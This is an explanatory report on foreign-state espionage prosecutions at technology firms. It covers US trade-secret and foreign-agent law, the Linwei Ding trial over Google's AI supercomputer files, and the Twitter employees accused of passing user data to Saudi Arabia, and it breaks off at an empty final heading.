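# Foreign-state espionage cases at AI laboratories and large technology firms: the public record and how the cases came to light

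## What counts as a case and how one reaches court

Corporate espionage for a state means passing a company's confidential information to a foreign government or a body it controls. Hackers do some of this by breaking into the company's network. The rest depends on an insider, someone with authorised access to the company's offices, systems or information, usually an employee or contractor. Insider cases have a better public record because they can end with a named person in court. Much of that record is American because US federal courts post most of their filings online.

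In some of the best-known cases prosecutors charged or proved a foreign state's involvement, while in others officials only suspected it. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for China and of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage verdicts in August but let the theft verdicts stand. OpenAI dismissed Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026 after its staff found a hidden recorder. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting speech and faces no espionage charge, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in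 bugging case faces January trial* (2026). A headline the following week still described him as "suspected of spying".

### Three tests

Three questions keep such cases apart.

- The insider test: was the accused an insider at a large technology or AI company? Chip makers, telephone companies and social networks count, and so do contractors. A hacker with no inside access does not.
- The recipient test: do prosecutors or other officials allege that a foreign state, or a foreign instrumentality, received the information or was meant to?
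- The charge test: have prosecutors filed a public criminal charge against a named person?

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a "foreign instrumentality" is any company, institute or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A private company does not qualify merely because its head office is in Beijing or Riyadh, and much confusion in press coverage comes from treating "a Chinese company" and "China" as the same recipient.

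All three tests concern allegations, so a case can pass them all and still end in acquittal, as Ding's did on the espionage counts. If an engineer takes designs to a domestic rival, the case passes the insider and charge tests but fails the recipient test, which makes it an ordinary trade-secret case. If a company or official accuses an unnamed employee of working for a foreign state, the accusation may pass the insider and recipient tests, but without a charge the accused has no forum in which to answer.

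### The three main crimes

Congress created two of the three relevant crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both concern trade secrets, meaning information that has value because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Courts have accepted locked rooms, need-to-know access and confidentiality agreements as reasonable steps, according to *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a Congressional Research Service legal briefing for members of Congress. A defence lawyer can therefore challenge the company's security practices as well as the evidence against the client.

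| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Acting as an agent of a foreign government (section 951) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A trade secret | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | None needed |
| Who gains | The defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent would benefit | The defendant intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | No benefit needed |
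| Harm to the owner | Not needed | The defendant intended or knew that the owner would suffer injury | Not needed |
| State's role | Beneficiary | None needed | Gives direction or exercises control |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Largest standard fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The prison terms and fines apply to each count (each separate charge). A court can raise the fine above the standard amount, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. For organisations, the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section caps the fine at $10 million or three times the value of the stolen secret, whichever is greater. For theft of trade secrets, the fixed amount is $5 million instead of $10 million.

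Theft of trade secrets under section 1832 requires an intended economic benefit, while a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage is enough for espionage under section 1831, as the Congressional Research Service notes from the legislative history. Neither crime requires that anyone actually receive the benefit. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalty as the completed crime, even if the information was not a real trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the model instruction for juries in California and other western states, it is enough that the defendant reasonably believed it was one.

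Courts have disagreed about what a defendant must know to be convicted of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department says the defendant only has to know that the information belonged to someone else. In 2009, a federal judge in California required proof that the defendant knew it was a trade secret, but in 2023 an appeals court in another region accepted proof that the defendant knew it was proprietary.

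Section 951, the U.S. Code's *Agents of foreign governments* section, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate in the country "subject to the direction or control of a foreign government or official". The law excludes diplomats, openly acknowledged officials and, with some exceptions, people engaged in a legal commercial transaction. Prosecutors rarely use it. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists three prosecutions for fiscal year 2026 through May.

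### One copied file

An invented example shows how the three crimes differ. Ellis, an engineer at an AI laboratory in California, copies a file to her personal account. The file describes how the laboratory keeps thousands of chips busy while it trains a model. Few of her colleagues are allowed to open it, and the access logs record the copy.

If Ellis plans to use the file at a start-up she is founding with private investors, prosecutors have a trade-secret theft case, whether the start-up is in Seattle or Shanghai. If she only wanted a souvenir of her best work, they probably have no case under either trade-secret law, though the laboratory can dismiss her and sue.

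If a foreign government's investment fund instead owned most of the start-up, and Ellis knew it, the start-up would be a foreign instrumentality and prosecutors could charge her with economic espionage. They could also bring that charge if she gave the file to a state research institute for free, out of loyalty.

In another version of the case, a foreign ministry official asks Ellis to report on the laboratory before she copies anything, and she agrees. She is guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government once she acts on that agreement without telling the Attorney General, even if she sends only the staff telephone list, which is not a trade secret. If she sends the chip file, prosecutors could also charge her with economic espionage.

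The hard version lies in between. The start-up is private, but Ellis has told investors that it will serve her home country's industrial plan, and she has applied for a government grant. The file and the access logs are identical in every version. The versions differ only in a handful of messages, contracts and applications, from which jurors must infer whether Ellis knew that the copying would benefit that government. Ding's espionage verdicts failed on this element because the judge found too little evidence that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit.

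### From referral to appeal

Most cases begin out of public view. A company notices odd downloads or a strange device, looks into it, and refers the matter to the FBI, which has primary responsibility for investigating both trade-secret crimes. OpenAI made such a referral after identifying the employee it suspected, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. In other cases, agents approach the company first. Nothing becomes public at this point unless the company announces it or sues the employee, which a 2016 law lets it do in federal court. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, including that a trial might expose the secret they want to protect. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1139*, Congress meant the confidentiality rules for these prosecutions to encourage reporting.

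The FBI's investigation can last months or years. Agents read logs and interview colleagues, and prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens, to demand documents. Jurors and prosecutors must keep the grand jury's proceedings secret, but witnesses may talk about their testimony. To search a home or an email account, agents need a warrant, which they get by swearing to facts that establish probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that the search will find evidence of it. Judges usually seal these sworn statements. The suspect learns of a house search when the agents arrive and receives a list of what they took, but usually isn't told the reasons for the search.

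Prosecutors then bring the case to court with a complaint or an indictment. A complaint is an investigator's sworn statement that starts the case on probable cause, before a grand jury has acted. An indictment is a set of formal charges that a grand jury has voted. Either can stay sealed until the arrest so that the suspect does not flee or destroy evidence. When the suspect is already abroad, prosecutors may keep the charges sealed and hope for an arrest in a third country, or they may unseal them and name someone they will probably never try.

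The arrest and the unsealing usually bring the first public news. In Alfozan's case they were four days apart, according to the dates in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The disclosure gap, which runs from the first alleged act to the first public account of it, matters more for judging how well the public is informed, and it can last years. A complaint tends to be detailed and may be the only detailed account available for a long while, but it gives only one side's account.

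Within days a judge may hold a detention hearing to decide whether the accused waits for trial in jail. Prosecutors argue that the accused will flee or is dangerous, and the defence offers a bond (money or property that the accused loses by failing to appear), an ankle monitor or a curfew. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at this hearing, so untested allegations enter the public record. AFP reported that at Alfozan's first hearing prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for plane tickets, although the complaint alleged no spying.

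After an arrest on a complaint, prosecutors normally have 30 days to obtain an indictment from a grand jury. The grand jury has 16 to 23 members, hears only the prosecution's side, and needs twelve votes to indict. The indictment becomes public, but the testimony behind it generally stays secret. A defendant who intends to plead guilty often waives indictment and accepts an "information", a charge that the prosecutor signs alone. Prosecutors can also return to the grand jury for a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and often adds charges. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* shows that Ding's case began with four counts of theft of trade secrets. The economic espionage counts came almost a year later. Early charges are therefore poor evidence of what prosecutors will finally allege.

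Before trial, prosecutors hand their evidence to the defence, mostly out of public view. In trade-secret cases, the U.S. Code requires the judge to make whatever orders are "necessary and appropriate" to preserve confidentiality, and the company may argue under seal before the judge allows any disclosure. If the judge orders disclosure anyway, the government can appeal without waiting for a verdict, though not over material it has already given to the defence. Judges may also limit what the public sees during the trial. As a result, an indictment tends to describe the stolen material in a line or two, and outsiders can seldom judge how valuable it was.

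Most federal defendants plead guilty. In a plea agreement, the accused admits specific facts in writing and in open court, and prosecutors commonly drop the other counts in return. The admission settles only the count it covers, and the dropped counts remain allegations, so someone first accused of helping a state may admit only to theft. Any promise to cooperate with investigators may stay under seal.

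At a trial, the prosecution has to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, and witnesses and most exhibits are public. The jury gives a verdict without reasons. Prosecutors can also drop a case during a trial. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reported that they dropped a 15-year-old case against a group of Chinese steel companies, over DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a few days into a month-long trial.

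The defence can ask for a judgment of acquittal, a judge's ruling that the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. These rulings are uncommon because the judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. The written reasons are often the best public analysis of the proof. If the jury has already convicted, as it had in Ding's case, the government may appeal, because a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. If the judge acquits before the jury decides, the government cannot appeal, because the constitution bars trying a person twice for the same offence.

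The judge sets the sentence, starting from advisory guidelines that in theft cases depend heavily on the dollar value of the loss. Sentences are usually well below the maximum stated in the press release. The judge must also order restitution to the victim. Both sides' arguments about the sentence are largely public, but the probation officer's report on the defendant is confidential. A convicted defendant can then appeal to a regional court (the Ninth Circuit for California), whose opinion may appear years after the arrest.

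### Why prosecutors often leave the state out

Under the Justice Department's *Economic Espionage* policy, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, the Assistant Attorney General who heads the National Security Division must approve every economic espionage charge. That division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section reviews the request first. The rule began with Attorney General Janet Reno's promise to Congress in 1996 that senior officials would approve every prosecution under the new Economic Espionage Act for five years. When the promise lapsed in October 2001, the department renewed the requirement for economic espionage but dropped it for theft of trade secrets, according to its *Criminal Resource Manual 1122*. For theft, the department "strongly" urges prosecutors to consult its computer crime specialists but leaves the decision to the prosecutors.

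The local office must still consult the counterintelligence section in Washington on how to treat a theft case with a foreign angle if there is a reasonable question whether the case affects national security. Consultation is less demanding than approval, but there is little time for either when a suspect is about to leave the country.

Proving the link to a government is the larger obstacle. Company logs can show that someone copied a file, but evidence of the link may depend on people and records in a country that will not cooperate, or on intercepted messages that intelligence agencies do not want read out in court. Proving the link adds only five years to a maximum sentence that judges seldom approach. If the charge does not require a foreign state's involvement, prosecutors also do not have to settle on a motive. In Alfozan's case they wrote in October 2026 that he might have wanted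 to enrich himself, to aid a foreign government, "or both", and that his conduct was criminal in any event. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that by late November prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage.

An espionage charge is a fairly strong sign that senior officials believed they could prove a state's role, though Ding's acquittal on those counts shows that they can be wrong. The absence of an espionage charge is much harder to interpret. The charge sheet alone does not show whether prosecutors charged only theft because no state was involved, or because theft was the part of a larger case that they were able and willing to argue in public.

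## The Google trial: Linwei Ding's convictions and partial acquittal

Senior officials approved economic espionage charges against Linwei Ding, and he was convicted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an FBI assistant director called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Almost seven months later, the trial judge overturned the conviction, mostly because of the timing of the evidence. Ding took Google's files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the best evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind comes from the following autumn and winter.

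### What Ding took

Ding, whose colleagues called him Leon, came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. In a long account of the trial, the business magazine The Wire China describes him as a mid-level software engineer in Sunnyvale, California, who took notes on everything, including a self-help book. He worked with Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). His work included clustering, which means joining thousands of chips so that they work as one computer.

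The largest AI models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers split the model and its training data across thousands of chips. At each step of training, every chip computes its share and exchanges results with the others. The next step cannot start until the exchange finishes, so one slow connection or broken chip can leave the rest idle. Two companies with identical chips can therefore get very different amounts of training out of them, depending on the network and the software that assigns the work.

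According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding's files described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them. They also described the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for fast traffic inside its AI supercomputers.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website, into the Notes program on his company laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google cloud account. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this copying stripped out the author names and folder details that the company's monitoring software needed to recognise a sensitive document.

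Press reports give the haul as 500 files, 1,000 files, 2,000 pages or 14,000 pages. The figures differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Uploads that prosecutors alleged in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Uploads that prosecutors alleged in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors finally said Ding uploaded |
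| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter put him forward to six companies, one of which, Meituan, thought he had too little GPU development experience. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data encryption start-up funded by the payments company Ant Group. The two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files, the first batch in the case. In June, Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, which he accepted while staying at Google. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors later called trade secrets.

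In August Yuan asked him over WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, whether he knew Moma and would tell Rongshu's software staff about it. Ding said it would be better to talk in person. When Yuan asked whether there were confidentiality requirements, Ding answered that the documents had them, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". The exchange hurt Ding because it showed that he knew the documents were confidential. It also gave the defence an argument, since he was offering Yuan what he remembered and said nothing about the files.

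Ding first visited Rongshu's offices in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. By February 2023 he and Yuan had a plan to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training a large language model. In March they hired consultants to raise $5 million to $8 million, and Yuan picked the name Zhisuan ("smart computing"). Three venture capital firms heard the pitch in April, but none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April.

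The uploads ended at about the same time. They continued to April 2023 in the Justice Department's account of the trial evidence, while the first indictment dated the last one 2 May, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors told the jury that the timing was no coincidence. They said Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

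Ding went ahead without Rongshu. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese incubator that gives start-ups money and training in return for a share of the company. Prosecutors said his demonstration video showed Google's technology. He listed a Google vice-president he had never met, Aamer Mahmood, as a reference, with a Gmail address that prosecutors said was Ding's own. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address asking for a call, whoever replied said that a phone call would be better than video. The next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

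Ding registered Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October 2023. Some press reports date the company's founding to 2022, which would help the prosecution's argument about intent, but the Justice Department dates it to early 2023, and the WeChat messages are consistent with that.

Ding's state-linked contacts began that autumn. In early November he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if he invested too. The next day Ding met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed an agreement with a research institute at a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for national and provincial projects.

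At the MiraclePlus investor day in Beijing in late November, Ding claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips. In his slides, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform for conditions in China, and listed the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon, a think tank of China's industry ministry and a research institute of China Mobile as prospective customers. MiraclePlus published a write-up of his offer in Chinese the following day.

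### How Google and the FBI found out

Google's security staff had already investigated Ding that December after noticing that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal drive, some with information about colleagues. They suspected that he planned to leave and recruit those colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China, where Ding was raising money. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case. Meanwhile an intern in California was swiping Ding's badge at the office so that he appeared to be there. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often swiped for one another.

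Later that month Ding downloaded the files from the cloud account to his own computer. He returned to California, gave notice on 26 December and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. About two days after he gave notice, someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, told Google's security staff about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour. The next morning he came in on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it.

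Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down Ding's door at six the next morning, a day before his flight. They took his passport and interviewed him, and he told them that he had taken notes on confidential material "only for my career". The jury never heard this statement because the agents had not read him his rights and the judge ruled that he had reasonably believed he was not free to leave.

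The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives the company too much credit for detecting the theft, since Google had closed its own inquiry before the outsider's tip. Google's witnesses explained that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific".

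### From four counts to fourteen

The public first heard of the case on 6 March 2024, when agents arrested Ding on the original four theft counts, about 21 months after the first upload. Attorney General Merrick Garland and FBI Director Christopher Wray both spoke publicly about it. In February 2025 a grand jury returned the new indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. It sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each, 14 counts in all.

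Such charges had become politically sensitive. In 2022 the Biden administration had ended the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage, after a run of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. In April 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria indicated he would probably let the espionage counts go to trial, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have pursued the case had it involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the trial the defence argued that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, a claim Chhabria rejected in June 2026, Law360 reported.

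### Eleven days in court

Ding pleaded not guilty to every count, and his trial opened in San Francisco on 12 January 2026. Prosecutors argued that he wanted more than his own abilities could get him. "He stole, cheated, and lied," prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury. His lies about the reference and the badge, and his denial to Fuller, were well documented. Prosecutors presented the uploads alongside his messages with Yuan and his pitches to investors. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let a competitor skip much of the design work on an AI supercomputer, work that Google had spent more than ten years on.

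For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to connect Ding's conduct to the Chinese state. Their strongest document was his late-2023 application to a Shanghai district's talent plan, a government programme that funds experts abroad to bring their skills to China. Ding wrote that he wanted to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" on a par with the rest of the world. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two government-controlled bodies by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips.

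Ding's lawyers first attacked the theft counts, arguing that Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect the documents. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some files had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. "No one seemed to know what the system was," Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said of Google's labels.

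The figure of 160,000 is less damaging in law than it sounds, because a company can share a secret widely among people who have promised to keep it. The patents were potentially a better argument because information in a published patent is no longer secret, but that argument could only work document by document. In her opening statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors that being a bad employee was not a crime and asked them to hold the government to its burden of proof on each of the 105 documents.

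Fondo also argued in closing that Ding had done nothing with the copied files: "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after the uploads. The defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Fondo's argument was weak against the theft counts, which do not require that anyone actually benefit from the theft, but stronger against the claim that Ding meant the files for a government.

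The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January. The verdict form required jurors to mark which of the 105 documents were trade secrets. Three hours allowed less than two minutes per document, which left little time to consider when Ding had first thought of the Chinese state. Fondo said he respected the verdict but disagreed with it, and Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing.

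### When the intent had to exist

The defence asked for an acquittal or a new trial in February 2026. Economic espionage required Ding to have intended or known, when he took the secrets, that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Prosecutors had proved a theft that ended in April 2023 and an interest in state customers that began around September. They had two ways to address this difference in timing.

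One of the prosecution's arguments was that Ding committed a later theft in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. The talent plan application was made that same month, so if the download was itself a crime, the act and the intent coincided. At a hearing on 12 May, prosecutor Roland Chang called the uploads and the downloads "two separate instances of the same crime", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Chhabria disagreed, saying that each upload had taken something new from Google, but the download only moved what Ding had already stolen.

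The U.S. Code's section on economic espionage helps the government more than the judge's remark suggests. It covers stealing a trade secret, but it separately covers downloading one without authorisation and possessing one knowing that it is stolen. A prosecutor could therefore build a case on Ding's possession of the files in December 2023. But Chhabria also objected that prosecutors had not told the jury that the December download was a theft, a problem the wording of the statute could not fix. "You can’t change things after the fact," Fondo said at the next hearing, in June, adding that a few sentences at trial would have been enough.

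Prosecutor Casey Boome also argued that Ding could have conceived the plan to work with state bodies as early as May 2022, and that jurors could infer this from his later carrying it out. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" in May. In June he said the inference was a "real stretch" even for the uploads of spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

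On 29 June the judge upheld the theft counts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no evidence that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. He found only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

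Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element, according to *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026). Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, takes his words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" as a description of the theft. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) presents the case as evidence that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A defendant who improvises leaves little evidence of a long-term plan and may not have one.

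### The case for the jury's view

The jurors disagreed with the judge on the same evidence, and they had some good reasons to. There is rarely a record of when a person formed an intent, so jurors in ordinary fraud trials infer it from what the defendant did next. A judge asked to acquit must allow the prosecution such inferences if they are reasonable. Boome said it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could think Ding already had in mind what he did a few months later.

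The judge had also allowed a similar inference. He found that Ding intended to benefit Zhisuan throughout the uploads, although the company had no name until March 2023 and was not registered until October. If jurors could infer that intent before the company had a name, they could also reasonably consider who its customers would be. Few customers in China need a cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips, and many of those on Ding's list were state bodies or state-owned companies. Since knowledge of the benefit is enough, jurors could reason that someone planning to sell a copy of Google's supercomputer in China knows roughly who will gain.

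This argument is stronger for the earlier uploads. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 documents by July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when his known partner in China was a private company that worked on encryption. To convict on those, a juror would have to believe that he foresaw state customers for a product that he and Yuan had not yet planned. The uploads of February to April 2023 are harder to judge. By then the two men had a supercomputer plan, but they were pitching it to private investors, and if one had invested, Zhisuan might have found private customers too.

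Prosecutors usually prove this kind of intent through communications, payments or a documented relationship with the state, according to The Next Web. In this case they had Ding's messages from 2022 and 2023, and those from the period of the uploads were about jobs, investors and Nvidia chips. On that evidence, the judge's view seems stronger for most of the documents. For the last uploads, a jury could reasonably have convicted or acquitted, which is normally a reason to let its verdict stand.

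### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines range was zero to six months, the lowest there is, which implies that the court attributed little or no provable loss to the theft, despite testimony about ten years of design work.

Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. Chhabria found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, which drew on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. He spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". This is hard to reconcile with the description "disorganized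 and feeble" from twelve days earlier, unless the first phrase refers to the copying and the second only to the business.

The missing day may matter to Ding, a permanent resident who could be deported. Under US immigration law, a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more generally counts as an aggravated felony, which makes a non-citizen deportable and rules out most ways to contest removal.

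Reports put the restitution Ding must pay Google at a little over $189,000, but they differ on the fine. Mint gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. One of them has probably misplaced a zero, and the written judgment would be needed to confirm the correct figure.

In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network over the theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The executive branch can impose sanctions without proving a case to a jury, so the acquittal did not prevent them. If Zhisuan was already defunct, as Ding's lawyers had said, the sanctions may have little practical effect on it.

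Ding was by then appealing his conviction. A government appeal against the acquittal remains unconfirmed, and the Justice Department had not said when the ruling came out whether it would bring one. The Next Web describes the standard for such an appeal as demanding, but the government could still succeed because the Ninth Circuit would review the evidence without deferring to Chhabria. If the court sided with the jury, Ding would have to be resentenced.

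## The Twitter trial: two employees and Saudi Arabia

Ahmad Abouammo was in contact with the Saudi state before he opened private user data at Twitter (now X), whereas Linwei Ding's contacts with the Chinese state came after he had copied Google's files. Abouammo looked after prominent Middle Eastern users for Twitter. In December 2014 he met an aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman in London, and the aide gave him a luxury watch. About a week later Abouammo began opening the private details of an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption.

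In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of a foreign government, among other crimes. It was the first US spying case to involve Saudi Arabia, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). Prosecutors also accuse Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, of looking up user data for Saudi Arabia. He left for Saudi Arabia in 2015 and has not stood trial.

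### What each man could see

Abouammo, a dual US-Lebanese citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 as media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. About half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so dealing with Saudi officials and celebrities was a normal part of the job. He passed their requests for the blue "verified" badge and their complaints about impostors to other staff, who made the decisions.

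For this work Abouammo had a tool called Profile Viewer, which displayed a user's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Such details can identify the person behind an anonymous account. The trial judge, Edward Chen, wrote in a December 2022 order, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), that Twitter gave the tool to its media partnerships managers. This trial evidence contradicted WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*, which reported that Abouammo was not authorised to see private information. The company's rules forbade the managers to share the data with outsiders or to accept gifts worth more than $100.

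Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep the service running, and could open more user data than Abouammo.

Headlines about "thousands" of accounts conflate the allegations against Abouammo and Alzabarah. In announcing the charges in November 2019, prosecutors alleged that Saudi agents had searched Twitter's systems for data on known critics "and thousands of other Twitter users", according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. They accused Abouammo of spying on only three accounts, according to GigaLaw's *U.S. Charges Two Ex-Twitter Employees with Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019), and his trial centred on two. Alzabarah must therefore be the one accused of accessing almost all of the thousands, and no jury has tested that allegation.

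### The watch, the dossier and the wire transfers

Abouammo met the aide, Bader Binasaker, in June 2014, when a group of Saudi entrepreneurs toured Twitter's headquarters. Binasaker managed Prince Mohammed's personal finances, travelled with him and ran his charitable foundation, MiSK. After the tour he made an ordinary request, asking Abouammo to get the prince's account verified.

In November Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, asked Abouammo for a short meeting and introduced himself as a social media adviser to a senior member of the royal family. Prosecutors allege that he was a go-between for the Saudi government. Six days after they met, Abouammo wrote to Binasaker to propose that they meet in London.

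At the London meeting, Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later offered for sale at $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed account that published alleged secrets of the royal family. In January 2015, Binasaker emailed Abouammo a dossier accusing the account's owner of breaking Saudi law by slandering the royals.

By then Abouammo had already begun viewing the account. According to Twitter's logs, he opened it in Profile Viewer about a week after the London meeting and on six more days over the next ten weeks. In February he viewed its phone number and email address, as well as the email address of @HSANATT, an account Binasaker had written to him about and Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.

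Binasaker began sending money the same month, starting with a $100,000 wire to an account in Lebanon that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo moved some of it to the United States in transfers of about $10,000, labelled "family fund". In March, the day after a phone call with Binasaker, Abouammo messaged him, "we will delete evil my brother". Binasaker replied with a thumbs up.

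Abouammo left Twitter for Amazon on 22 May 2015. The U.S. Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty Of Acting As An Agent* wrongly gives the date as May 2021. In July 2015 Binasaker sent another $100,000 and apologised for the delay. Abouammo, who no longer worked at Twitter, replied, "Need anything from Twitter?" A third payment of $100,000 went to his new consulting company in early 2016.

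He had meanwhile introduced Binasaker to Alzabarah, who wanted a job in Saudi Arabia. Alzabarah sent his CV to Almutairi and met him in February 2015. On 14 May, Alzabarah travelled to Washington to see Binasaker, who was there with a Saudi delegation. A week later, the day before Abouammo left the company, Alzabarah first accessed the @mujtahidd account, and he continued to access it until at least September.

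### How the case surfaced

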